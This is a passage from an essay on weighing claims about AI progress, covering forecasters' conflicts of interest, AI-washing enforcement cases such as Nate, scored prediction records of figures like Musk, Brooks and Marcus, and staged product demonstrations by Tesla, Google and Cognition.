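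The period also favoured people who habitually predict fast progress, but Musk's record at Tesla shows that the same habit can produce wrong predictions elsewhere. In 2016 he said that every car Tesla made had the hardware for full self-driving. One buyer later sued, alleging that they had relied on that statement and on another, that a Tesla would be able to drive itself across the country within the following year, according to *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case* (2025). Musk was wrong by years, even though he knew more about Tesla's system than any outsider did.

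Todd's rule is hard to extend to longer forecasts for a different reason. Eighteen months of forecasts can't show whether executives are late by up to a year whatever the deadline, or take up to three times as long as they say. Something they promise in five years would take five or six in the first case, but could take fifteen in the second.

### Optimists choose the field

Forecasts can lean towards optimism even if every forecaster is honest. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) describes two ways this could happen. People who expect AI to succeed soon are more likely to make a career of it, and experts make most of the predictions that others find credible. Predictions of near events are also more likely to be published than predictions of distant ones. AI Impacts, the research group behind Katja Grace's surveys, guessed that career choice makes the median predicted date for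 human-level AI about two decades earlier, and that selective publication makes it less than a decade earlier.

Selective publication can have a larger effect on what a newspaper reader sees. Suppose a hundred researchers predict when some advance will happen, and their answers are normally distributed around 2050 with a standard deviation of ten years. If journalists quote only the five earliest dates, the average published date will be about 2030, twenty years before the group's average. An editor who wants a dissenting voice and calls the most dismissive professor in the department skews the coverage the other way.

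Both effects are plausible, but correcting for them would have made some important forecasts worse. The researchers surveyed in December 2024 expected AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics in about 2054. Adding two decades to correct for the optimism of people who go into AI would have moved that date to 2074, but OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. AI Impacts's estimate concerned human-level AI rather than theorems, so this example doesn't refute it. But it shows the risk of correcting for one known bias when a forecast may contain a larger error in the opposite direction.

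### Securities analysts

Finance allows a cleaner test, because share analysts publish dated opinions that can soon be checked against prices, and their employers' conflicts of interest are on record. *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) compared "buy" recommendations for companies that had recently gone public. Some came from analysts at the bank that had sold the new shares, and the rest from analysts at unconnected firms. The shares recommended by the banks' own analysts did worse afterwards. Those analysts were well placed to know the companies, but their knowledge evidently didn't make up for the conflict. Investors only partly allowed for it.

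*Analyzing the Analysts* (Hong and Kubik, 2003) found that analysts who made accurate forecasts were more likely to move to prestigious firms, but that among equally accurate analysts, the optimists did better. Accuracy counted for less and optimism for more when analysts covered companies that their own employer had taken public.

The same interest can also encourage both high and low forecasts. In *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts* (2004), Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki studied a pattern in which analysts start with profit forecasts that are too high, then lower them until the company can beat them on the day it reports. The pattern was strongest where the company or its managers were about to sell shares. An AI company could similarly gain from raising expectations for the next decade while lowering them for the model it releases next month.

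The finance research is stronger evidence for discounting forecasts by interested parties than Todd's scoring is against it, because it covers many more forecasts and includes a comparison group with no conflict of interest. But analysts at rival banks can read the same accounts, while OpenAI's rivals can't inspect its unreleased models. AI executives may therefore have a larger knowledge advantage than analysts do, which could offset more of their bias.

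### Bets and spending

A claimant can make a statement more credible by arranging to lose something if it is false. Economists call this a costly signal, and the simplest kind is a bet with written terms. In December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten agreed hard tasks by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses.

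The odds are more informative than the size of the stakes. Brundage would break even if his chance of winning were 20,000 ÷ 22,000, or 91%, so if he cared only about the money, he must have thought AI's chance was at least that high. Marcus needed only to think it was below 91%, which even a fairly enthusiastic believer in AI could have thought. The bet is therefore stronger evidence of Brundage's confidence in AI than of Marcus's doubt. Publicity matters too, though, and $20,000 may be a small price for it.

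A company that spends billions on data centres will lose money if demand doesn't appear, so the spending suggests that its managers believe at least part of what they say. They may still think success is unlikely. An investment with a 10% chance of returning thirty times the money and a 90% chance of losing it all triples the money on average, so a fund can rationally invest while believing that the company will probably fail. Much of the money also belongs to other people, and once a company has spent it, its managers have a new reason to keep their forecasts high.

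Insiders' dealings in their own shares are a more personal signal. Debevoise's *The SEC and DOJ Signal Continued Focus on AI Washing* (2025) reports that the founder of the shopping start-up Nate, whom US authorities charged with fraud in 2025, sold some of his shares to an investor, while the company's other backers lost tens of millions of dollars.

### What US law penalises

Legal liability can also make some kinds of false statement expensive. US courts treat vague praise as puffery, on the theory that no reasonable investor would rely on it, and a statute protects many forecasts from liability. But knowingly false statements of present fact can be fraud.

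| Statement | Example | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Puffery | Tesla's driving technology is "superhuman" | No liability |
| Forecast | A launch date for the technology | Often protected from investors' lawsuits |
| Present fact | An app completes purchases "without human intervention" | Fraud, if the speaker knows it is false and it matters to investors |

The protection for forecasts is called a safe harbor. Under the U.S. Code, a company can defeat an investor's lawsuit by identifying a statement as forward-looking and attaching "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could go wrong. Without such warnings, it can still win if the investor fails to prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false. The statute joins these defences with "or", so on its face good warnings protect even a forecast that the speaker doesn't believe. The safe harbor covers only companies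 that report regularly to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. It excludes statements connected with an initial public offering and applies to private lawsuits, not government cases.

Tesla's investors ran into both obstacles when they sued over what Musk and the company had said about self-driving. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in September 2024. *Tesla, Musk Get Investor Lawsuit Over Self-Driving Tech Tossed* (Bloomberg Law, 2024) reports that she found most of the statements were protected as forecasts, too general, or not false when made. According to the Daily Journal, she treated the projected launch dates as forecasts and "superhuman" as vague corporate optimism. *9th Circ. Tosses Tesla Investor Suit Over Self-Driving Tech* (Perera, 2025) reports that an appeals court upheld the dismissal on 2 December 2025. The court refused to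 rehear the case the following month.

Tesla's customers have got further in court. One who paid an extra $8,000 for the self-driving package persuaded a court to let him represent other buyers on some of his consumer law claims. In March 2026, Tesla asked an appeals court to reverse that decision, according to *Tesla Says Certified Class Did Not Prove Members Saw ‘Self-Driving’ Claim* (Mealey's, 2026).

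These rules give careful companies a reason to be vague, because a specific claim is easier to score as a forecast but carries more legal risk. Polek (2026), in *When AI Puffery Becomes Actionable Securities Fraud*, explains that calling a company "AI-driven" is probably harmless, but tying the phrase to customer numbers or expected AI revenue turns it into a claim that a court can check. Investors who sue over a claim with a number in it may still lose. GitLab, a software company, had told investors that it already had 14 AI features available, and a court dismissed the investors' suit in 2025 because they hadn't shown that the statements were false or that the company meant to deceive.

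Investors now bring such cases more often. They filed seven AI-related class actions in 2023 and fifteen in 2024, according to Law360 (2026), and Polek puts the 2025 figure at about sixteen, or roughly 8% of all federal securities class actions. The consultancy CRA (2026) identified 87 between 2021 and the first quarter of 2026. Outside federal securities law, Delaware's top business judge has also ruled that false claims about a working AI product aren't always puffery when a company uses them to attract investment (Bloomberg Government, *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case*, 2026).

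### AI washing and the Nate case

Regulators use the term "AI washing", modeled on "greenwashing", for false or exaggerated claims about a company's use of AI. The SEC settled its first two AI washing cases in March 2024. Delphia, an investment adviser in Toronto, had advertised that its AI learned from clients' data to "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big", but the SEC found that Delphia did not have this capability. Global Predictions, in San Francisco, had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2024).

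Individuals can face harsher penalties. The former chief executive of Kubient, an advertising company that claimed its AI could detect fake views, pleaded guilty to criminal charges and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison (Quinn Emanuel, *The First Real Test*, 2026).

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive marketing, announced a group of cases called Operation AI Comply in September 2024. *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026) reports that the FTC brought more than a dozen AI-washing cases in 2025, many over claims made to other businesses. The enforcement tracker State of AI lists amounts from $193,000 for the legal-help service DoNotPay to more than $20 million for Click Profit. Shadow AI Watch reports that the FTC set aside its order against the AI writing service Rytr in December 2025, after deciding that the original complaint fell short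 of the legal standard.

The charges against Albert Saniger, Nate's founder, are the most serious of these. Nate's app offered to complete purchases on any shopping website with a single tap. Prosecutors allege that Saniger raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI did this without human help, while the share of purchases the AI completed was "effectively zero". According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre entered the orders by hand. Saniger faces one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. In a parallel civil case, *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025), the SEC puts the sum at over $42 million and seeks penalties, repayment of his gains and a ban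 on his serving as a company officer or director.

Saniger has pleaded not guilty, and a court released him on a $250,000 bond. Both cases were at an early stage in June 2026, when Quinn Emanuel reported that the criminal court had set a status conference for 5 November. A verdict in the criminal case would be an unusual test of the law on AI washing, since most earlier cases ended in settlements.

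All these cases concern what a product could do at the time. Fleischaker advises companies to distinguish plans from current capabilities, because a claim about what a product does now needs evidence that it already does it. The risk of liability is therefore some reason to believe a listed company's statement that its system already performs a task, but very little reason to believe its chief executive's forecast of AGI. Even for claims about current capabilities, the deterrent is uneven, since Delphia's penalty was small compared with the sums that start-ups raise.

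### Critics, safety organisations and authors

The marker also applies to the people who describe this enforcement. Fleischaker's firm (Holland & Knight) and Quinn Emanuel both sell advice to companies worried about such cases, so they gain if the crackdown sounds severe. That is a reason to check their accounts. The penalties that Quinn Emanuel reports for Delphia and Global Predictions match the SEC's announcement. Fleischaker's judgement that scrutiny has intensified is harder to verify. The SEC filed 348 enforcement actions of all kinds in the 2026 fiscal year (SEC, 2026), but one would need to know how many concerned AI, and how many did in earlier years.

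Sceptics have careers and audiences too. Marcus is known for criticising AI, and a run of successes for the technology would weaken his authority. Yann LeCun has founded a company to build an alternative to the text-trained models he criticises. Scholars who study hype benefit if hype is widespread and important. *Deep Hype* presents itself as a contribution to the emerging field of hype studies, which held its first conference in 2025 at the author's university.

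Organisations that warn about AI raise money from people who share their worry, and a forecast of imminent danger is more likely to bring in donations than a forecast of slow progress. Their staff are also self-selected, as AI researchers are, since people who think the danger remote seldom take such jobs. Todd had a stake in his results. In March 2025 he had argued there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of falling for executives' hype, so his finding that the executives were nearly right also vindicated him. He did report that his own forecasts had been too slow, which is some reassurance.

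These interests don't determine whether the person is right. Saniger wanted investors' money, but so do many founders whose products work. The case against him depends on the app's automation rate. According to the indictment, he restricted access to the dashboard that displayed the rate and told people the data were a trade secret. If true, that secrecy was a much better warning sign than his wish to raise money.

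## What the claimant's past predictions show

When a claimant's motives are unclear, a listener can still check how the claimant's earlier predictions turned out. In April 2024, Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any one human by the end of 2025, and that forecast failed. On 31 August 2026, he wrote that AI would be able to do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026), Gary Marcus treats this as the old prediction with a new date and complains that the media rarely mention how Musk's earlier forecasts fared.

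A useful track record includes all of a person's predictions, scored by rules written before the results came in, and compares the score with what a simple forecasting rule would have achieved. A few remembered failures may be fair grounds for complaint, but they are too few to show how well the person predicts.

### Which predictions count

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists only predictions that failed or are still open, so it can't show how often AI predictions fail. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) does include successes, but it picks the "loudest" predictions. By August 2026 it had settled five of them, and only one, a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, had come true.

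HN Predictions' *What Hacker News said would happen, and what actually did* (2026) tries to include every measurable forecast from Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. The site extracted 14,035, graded 5,807 that had come due, and found that 41% of those had come true cleanly. The forecasts cover many subjects besides AI, and because the collection aims to be complete, it includes easy ones. For example, somebody predicted on 12 November 2026 that Anthropic would probably go public that month, and it did so a week later.

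Old predictions also need checking against their sources, because some may be misquoted. In a famous failed prediction from 1970, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky is quoted as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was "three to eight years" away. Muehlhauser (2016), in a review of early AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy Project, traced the quotation to an article in Life magazine. Minsky vehemently denied having said it, and the article contained other errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

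In 1967, Minsky predicted that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. But the field as a whole was more cautious than its best-known quotations suggest. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, and 42% expected them to take more than 50 years.

### How luck imitates skill

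If 1,000 people guess the outcomes of five events, each with an even chance of happening, about 31 will get all five right by luck (1,000 ÷ 2^5). Any of those 31 can then cite their record as evidence of skill.

Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 have skill and get such questions right 80% of the time. Six or seven of the 20 will have perfect records (0.8^5 is 33%), but so will about 31 of the 980 guessers. Someone with a perfect record therefore has only about an 18% chance of being skilled. Longer records separate the groups better. If there are twenty events, about 13 skilled people and 6 guessers will get at least sixteen right, so someone who does has about a 68% chance of being skilled.

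That calculation assumes the events are independent. Correct predictions about AI tend to occur together, as they did in the 2022 tournament, so twenty of them may provide only as much evidence as a few independent ones.

### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions

The best-known study of AI predictions as a group contained a serious mistake. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of those 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint when the predictor gave a range. The predicted dates often differed by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala also compared 62 predictions by experts with 33 by non-experts and reported that they couldn't tell the two groups apart.

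Katja Grace later noticed that the public spreadsheet of the same data didn't record who was an expert. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the two researchers had apparently misread a column about how each predictor had reached a date. In that column, 62 predictions had the label "expert authority", which meant roughly that they relied on an expert's unexplained judgement. An expert who gave reasons could therefore count as a non-expert, and a journalist who quoted experts could count as an expert. Several people, including Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks, appeared in the comparison as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

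Armstrong then recounted an edited version of the data by the predictors' occupation. AGI researchers here are those who work specifically on human-level AI.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

These percentages are based on small numbers, but the groups no longer look identical. AGI researchers were the most optimistic, which fits the idea that optimists choose the field. The table can't show whether they were also the most accurate.

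Two of the original findings still hold, because neither depends on who was an expert. One is that predictions cluster 16 to 25 years ahead, where 34 of the 95 fall. According to Muehlhauser, the mathematician I. J. Good repeatedly made predictions in that range. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take about 20 years. In 1962 he guessed that an explosive advance in machine intelligence would come in 1978, 16 years later, and in 1970 that an "ultraintelligent machine" would arrive around 1994, about 24 years later.

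The other surviving result contradicts the popular joke that predictors expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Of the 55 predictions for which Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 put AI within five years of the predictor's expected death.

The cluster is weaker evidence than it looks. About 70% of the individual forecasts that Muehlhauser examined came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists, or people whom one interviewer questioned in 2011–12. People who read and talk to one another may well settle on similar dates. Still, a forecast of "about twenty years" deserves some suspicion, because people have been making it since the 1950s and seldom have to answer for it.

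### Musk and Kurzweil

Musk has been making predictions about self-driving cars for years, and when he has been wrong, he has almost always predicted progress too early. Rodney Brooks reports in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026) that ten years after Musk forecast that a Tesla would soon drive itself across the country, the company's "driverless" taxis all had a human driver on board or in a chase car. Brooks runs a robotics company, but it makes warehouse robots, not taxis.

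If a forecaster's predictions always come true a year late, a listener can add a year, but Musk's dates are harder to correct because they keep moving. In 2024 he predicted that AI could outthink any person within about 20 months. In 2026, 28 months later, he predicted superhuman digital work within 16 months. Marcus twice offered to bet him a million dollars and says he got no reply.

But a prediction can come true late. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks admits that he didn't foresee how far Musk's company SpaceX would scale up its Falcon 9 rocket, which had flown 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times eight years later. Musk's record is a good reason to distrust his dates, but a much weaker reason to think that what he describes will never happen.

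Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, has a record that looks poor on average, but that average would have been a bad guide to one impressive forecast. The programmer Dan Luu reviewed predictions by Kurzweil and several other futurists in 2022, and recalls in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* that they were generally wrong in both their results and their reasoning. But Kurzweil had long predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that a judge talking to it in writing couldn't tell it from a person. Armstrong and Sotala cited this prediction in 2012 as a model of a checkable claim. Brooks, who is not enthusiastic about language models, wrote after ChatGPT appeared that its performance "pushes way past the old comparisons".

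### Brooks's scorecard

Of these individuals, Brooks has the best-documented record. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Most say that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year, some that it will happen "by" a given year, and a few that it won't happen in his lifetime, by which he means before 2050. He leaves the original predictions and dates unchanged in each review. After eight years he concluded that they had held up pretty well but that he had been "a little too optimistic".

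Some of his predictions succeeded against the opinion of the time. He said that electric cars wouldn't reach 30% of US car sales before 2027, and remembers people taking great offence at his pessimism. The share in 2025 was below 8.5%. But robots have made less progress than he expected in helping elderly people and delivering parcels to the door.

The "no earlier than" wording helps him, though, because such a prediction fails only if the event comes early and succeeds even if the event never happens. His grading is also generous in places. He had predicted that the next big thing "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, building on work that researchers had already published. He counts large language models as a success for this prediction, though he acknowledges that he had no idea what form the next big thing would take. But language models are a kind of deep learning,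 as his own explanation of them shows, so a strict grader might not count them.

Brooks's most awkward prediction is that no driverless taxi service in a major US city would let passengers choose where to get in and out before 2032. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, appears to have beaten that date by at least seven years. Brooks classes this as "hemming and hawing" rather than a miss, because people at Waymo advise the cars remotely and gig workers go out to shut doors that passengers leave open.

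Waymo's cars do rely on human help. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, they sent staff requests to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights, the requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked junctions. But in mid-2026 Brooks relaxed his definition for another prediction, that such services wouldn't reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. He now counts Waymo's service, and the prediction still looks likely to hold because he expects the service to reach only about ten cities by the end of 2026. Under the same definition, he would have had to mark the 2032 prediction wrong. Both definitions are reasonable, but a grader should choose one before seeing the results and keep to it.

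### Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and expected the US government to take over its development by 2027 or 2028. Two years later, spending on AI had grown faster than he projected, and computing power and algorithms had improved at roughly the rate he expected. He was wrong that freely downloadable models would fade as American companies kept their methods secret, since in mid-2026 the best Chinese ones were only a few months behind the leading American systems.

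The verdict on one prediction changed within months. In spring 2026, AI revenue seemed well short of the $100 billion a year he had sketched. Todd reports that by July, OpenAI and Anthropic had reached that figure together, though neither had alone.

The predictions that bear on the essay's main conclusion aren't due yet. Aschenbrenner's success in predicting spending is some evidence that he understood the industry, but most critics of the essay doubted that more computing power would produce AGI, not that companies would buy more of it.

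Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the creators of the AI 2027 scenario, owes much of his reputation to "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story he published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He expected AI to match human experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025. In November 2022, Meta announced a system that had ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league. His forecast was too slow on that point, even though many people considered him a wild forecaster. A story like this is hard to score as a whole, and readers easily remember the passages that came true.

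The title of his later forecast, AI 2027, raises a different difficulty because readers can mistake the year for a median estimate. Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025) quotes him saying that his group's timelines were already "longer than 2027" when it published the scenario. Todd explains that the scenario showed the group's most likely single outcome rather than its median estimate. A forecaster could give AGI a 15% chance of arriving in 2027, more than in any other year, and an 80% chance of arriving later. If AGI doesn't arrive in 2027, those probabilities will still look sensible, but anyone who knows only the title will count the forecast as wrong. Forecasters should say which kind of estimate a date represents, preferably on the cover.

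### Marcus, Schmidt and the sceptics

Marcus regularly grades his own predictions and scores well. In *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, he counts sixteen of his seventeen "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. Two of those, from *25 AI Predictions for 2025* (2025), were that AGI wouldn't arrive that year and that no single system would solve more than four of the ten hard tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage.

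Both were sound predictions, but the score should be compared with a baseline. Someone who predicts that none of seventeen events will happen, when each has a 5% chance, can expect to be right about sixteen of them. Not all of Marcus's predictions were that easy, and Musk had publicly disagreed with him about AGI. But most forecasters hadn't, so being right about it did little to distinguish Marcus from them.

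Marcus's record is weaker on questions where something did happen. He concedes that he was "flat out wrong about investors", since he had doubted that OpenAI would raise another big round, and it raised one at a valuation of over $150 billion. His worst miss was dismissing Eric Schmidt's forecast about mathematics as "pure fantasy". In July 2025 Schmidt described the "San Francisco consensus" that AI would produce world-class mathematicians and programmers within one to two years, according to a summary of the podcast *Moonshots EP 183* (2025). Less than fourteen months later, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents working under its mathematicians had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

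Marcus's reasons for such judgements matter as well as the results. In *Nobel Prizes and The AI Hype Hall of Fame*, he rejected forecasts of Nobel-quality AI science partly because such work needs sound logic and originality, and he thought AI had mastered neither. That reasoning would also have ruled out the Navier–Stokes result. He has since changed his emphasis. In May 2026 he called an OpenAI result on a geometry problem from 1946 "clearly impressive" (*Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*). In a post on X, he objected to the assumption that success on easily verified mathematics will carry over to everything else. That position is reasonable but much narrower than calling the forecast fantasy.

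Schmidt's success doesn't make him a reliable forecaster either. By his own account, he was passing on what people in the industry believed. In April 2025 he had also relayed their belief that AI programmers would replace the vast majority of human ones within a year, which didn't happen. *Ex-Google CEO says superintelligence is tech’s holy grail* (Smith, 2025), published the day after the podcast, quoted his prediction of "specialized AI savants in every field within five years". Any judgment of that prediction should take into account his error about programmers as well as his success with mathematics.

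*Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, by a writer using the name davegoldblatt, covers a much larger set of Marcus's claims, 2,218 testable ones from his newsletter between 2022 and 2026. A large total can hide the pattern that matters to a listener, which is how his accuracy varies by subject. Marcus has been a good guide to whether language models would remain unreliable, but a poor one to whether investors would keep paying and whether AI would make discoveries in mathematics.

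Other sceptics have done worse. Luu graded Ed Zitron, a widely cited critic of the AI industry, who called Meta "kind of a dying company" in November 2024. Meta's revenue grew by 22% in 2025 and by 30% year on year in the first half of 2026. Luu objects more to the reasoning than to the result, because Zitron relied on outside estimates of Facebook's traffic instead of Meta's own user, revenue or profit figures. A forecaster can be unlucky with a sensible argument, or right for bad reasons, so Luu assesses the arguments as well as counting correct predictions. The arguments may be the better evidence when a forecaster has made few predictions.

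### Whether a record carries over

Superforecasters have the best general record of any group, but they were no more accurate than others about AI in either the 2022 tournament or Todd's scoring. This is probably because they had learned to expect little change, which usually works well in geopolitics but leads to large errors when a benchmark score can triple in a year.

Armstrong and Sotala offer a more general explanation, drawn from research on expert judgement. Experts tend to do well when they make similar judgements repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right. Someone who forecasts benchmark scores every year gets this practice, but someone who forecasts the arrival of AGI doesn't, because there is no earlier arrival to learn from.

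Skill at forecasting one aspect of AI can fail to carry over to another. Ajeya Cotra registered forecasts for 2025 in advance, and her results, in Planned Obsolescence, show that she was somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about revenue. Todd's forecasts for 2026 may err in the opposite directions. He predicted that AI would score 23% on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, which was far too low, as it had reached 53% a year early. But he thinks his median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies may be too high. A listener who labelled either forecaster "too slow" or "too fast" would adjust their forecasts for either benchmarks or revenue in the wrong direction.

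The link between short-range accuracy and long-range forecasts is weaker still. The Forecasting Research Institute divided the tournament's participants into four groups by their accuracy on the questions with known answers, then compared the groups' estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, so accurate forecasters were about as likely to be worried as inaccurate ones.

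This result compares people's short-run accuracy with their beliefs about 2100, because nobody can measure their accuracy about 2100 yet. Good short-range forecasters may also be good long-range ones, but neither side in the debate over AI risk can claim that the proven forecasters agree with it. Some medium-range evidence will arrive in 2030, when one of the questions due is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

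### How much weight a record deserves

A record is most useful for judging new claims that closely resemble the old ones. The 2026 State of AI Report, for example, makes nine predictions for 2027. Given the report's past hit rate of 48%, a reader who knew nothing else could expect four or five of them to come true. That rate is based on 69 predictions, and if they were independent, the true success rate could easily be anywhere from 36% to 60%. Most public figures have far fewer scored predictions, so their records should usually shift a listener's estimate only a little.

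A good record of predicting benchmark results a year ahead is very weak evidence for a claim about AGI in ten or twenty years. It suggests that the claimant is careful and follows the field, but it can't show that they know how general intelligence will develop. A bad record is also weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. Musk's missed deadlines are a reason to give his latest date almost no weight, but not a reason to bet against it.

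A claimant's record also matters less when the listener can see the evidence. If a forecast extends a trend in public data, anyone can redo the projection and judge its assumptions. When an executive cites unreleased results or an expert relies on a hunch, outsiders have little besides the record to judge by, so a long record on similar questions is worth asking for.

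## Staged demonstrations and evaluations that others can repeat

A claimant's record matters most when listeners can't see the evidence. A demonstration appears to show it to them, but the company staging the demonstration usually controls what they see. Before giving it much weight, a viewer would want to know who chose the task, how many attempts the company made, what it edited, whether a person helped, and whether outsiders can try the system.

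Hidden human help is the most damaging fault in a demonstration, because the system may then have done almost nothing, as prosecutors allege about Nate's shopping app. Selection and editing are harder to spot. A company can show only real footage of its system and still give a badly wrong impression of how often it works.

### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose a system succeeds with probability p each time the company films it, and the takes are independent. The chance of at least one success in n takes is:

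1 − (1 − p)^n

A system that succeeds one time in ten therefore has a 96% chance of at least one success in 30 takes (1 − 0.9^30).

| Success rate per take | Chance of a good clip from 1 take | From 10 takes | From 30 takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 96% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 90% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

A system that works 90% of the time is nine times as likely to succeed on a single live attempt as one that works 10% of the time, so a success is good evidence of reliability. If the company can choose from 30 takes, both systems will almost certainly produce a good clip. The more reliable system is then only 1.04 times as likely to produce one, so the clip is very weak evidence of reliability.

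Splicing takes has an even larger effect. Suppose a task has five steps and the system succeeds at each step half the time. It completes the whole task in 3% of attempts, and five takes give a 15% chance of at least one complete success. But if the crew carries on after every failed step, an editor can combine successful steps from the five takes, and the chance of being able to show the whole task working rises to 85%.

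### Tesla, Gemini and Devin

Tesla's 2016 video of a Model X driving itself had a caption saying that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". Musk shared it as proof that the car could drive through a city, join a highway and park with "no human input at all", according to This Is Tucson. In July 2022 Ashok Elluswamy, the director of Tesla's Autopilot software, testified in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. He said the system in the video couldn't stop at a red light and move off at a green one, although the car was shown doing both, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Video Promoting Self-Driving Was Staged, Engineer Testifies* (2023). The car was following a predetermined route and human drivers intervened, Boing Boing (2023) reports. On test runs along that route it had made mistakes and hit a fence, according to testimony quoted by Fortune (2023).

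Elluswamy said the video was meant "to portray what was possible to build into the system", not what customers could buy in 2016. That is a reasonable purpose for a concept film, but The Drive points out that the opening caption used the present tense. The caption therefore presented a forecast as something the car could already do. The forecast was also far too early. Brooks found that Tesla's taxis still had human drivers on hand nearly ten years later.

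In December 2023, Google released a video that appeared to show its Gemini model holding a live spoken conversation about what a camera saw. Google disclosed in the video's description that it had reduced the delays and shortened the answers (Tom's Hardware, *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged*). But there was no live conversation. Google had given Gemini still frames from the footage and typed prompts, according to the BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson established that the voice in the video was reading those prompts aloud (KSL's *Is Google's Gemini AI sizzle reel a little too good* gives her account).

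A Google vice president, Sissie Hsiao, told a Fortune (2023) conference that the video was "completely real" because the prompts and answers were real. Google also explained its method in a blog post on the day of the release. But most viewers would have taken the disclaimer to mean that the real system was slower and wordier, not that it worked from photographs. A system that processes live video has to pick out the important moments itself, but when it is given a still frame, the person who chose the frame has already done that.

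In March 2024 the start-up Cognition announced Devin, an AI agent that it said could do "real jobs" on the freelance site Upwork. *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024) included a video of one such job. A customer had asked for detailed instructions for running computer-vision models on an Amazon cloud server. According to 80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying*, Cognition gave Devin only the first sentence of the request, which didn't mention the instructions, and told it to figure the job out. Devin impressed viewers by finding and fixing a bug, but the bug was in a file that Devin had written. The words "road damage" in a search box suggested that Cognition had searched for a suitable job. Devin took many hours, while a critic with a YouTube channel about programming answered the customer's actual question in about 30 minutes. The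 customer later backed the critic, according to TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks*.

Outsiders had to join a waiting list at first, and Devin went on general sale only in December 2024. The research lab Answer.AI then spent a month giving it 20 tasks and published all of them in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025). Devin succeeded at 3, failed at 14 and gave inconclusive results on 3, and the testers couldn't predict which tasks would work. It failed at all five tasks that involved changing an existing project. On one of them, a team member spent several hours trying to rescue Devin's work before writing the feature alone in about 90 minutes. When asked for a set-up that the hosting service didn't support, Devin spent more than a day trying and invented features that didn't exist.

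Answer.AI tried only 20 tasks, so the 15% success rate it measured is consistent with a true rate of about 5% to 36%. It also chose the tasks, and several depended on its own unusual programming tools, which probably made the test harder than an average customer's work. But at a 15% success rate, Cognition would have an 80% chance of getting at least one good video in ten takes, so the early clips are compatible with the later failures.

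Cognition's announcement also included a benchmark result, which was a much better guide to Devin's abilities than the video. Devin had solved 13.86% of a random quarter of the tasks in SWE-bench, a software benchmark. The previous record for a system without help was 1.96%, so the company had good reason to be excited. But Devin still failed about six times in seven, which is roughly what Answer.AI found ten months later on quite different work.

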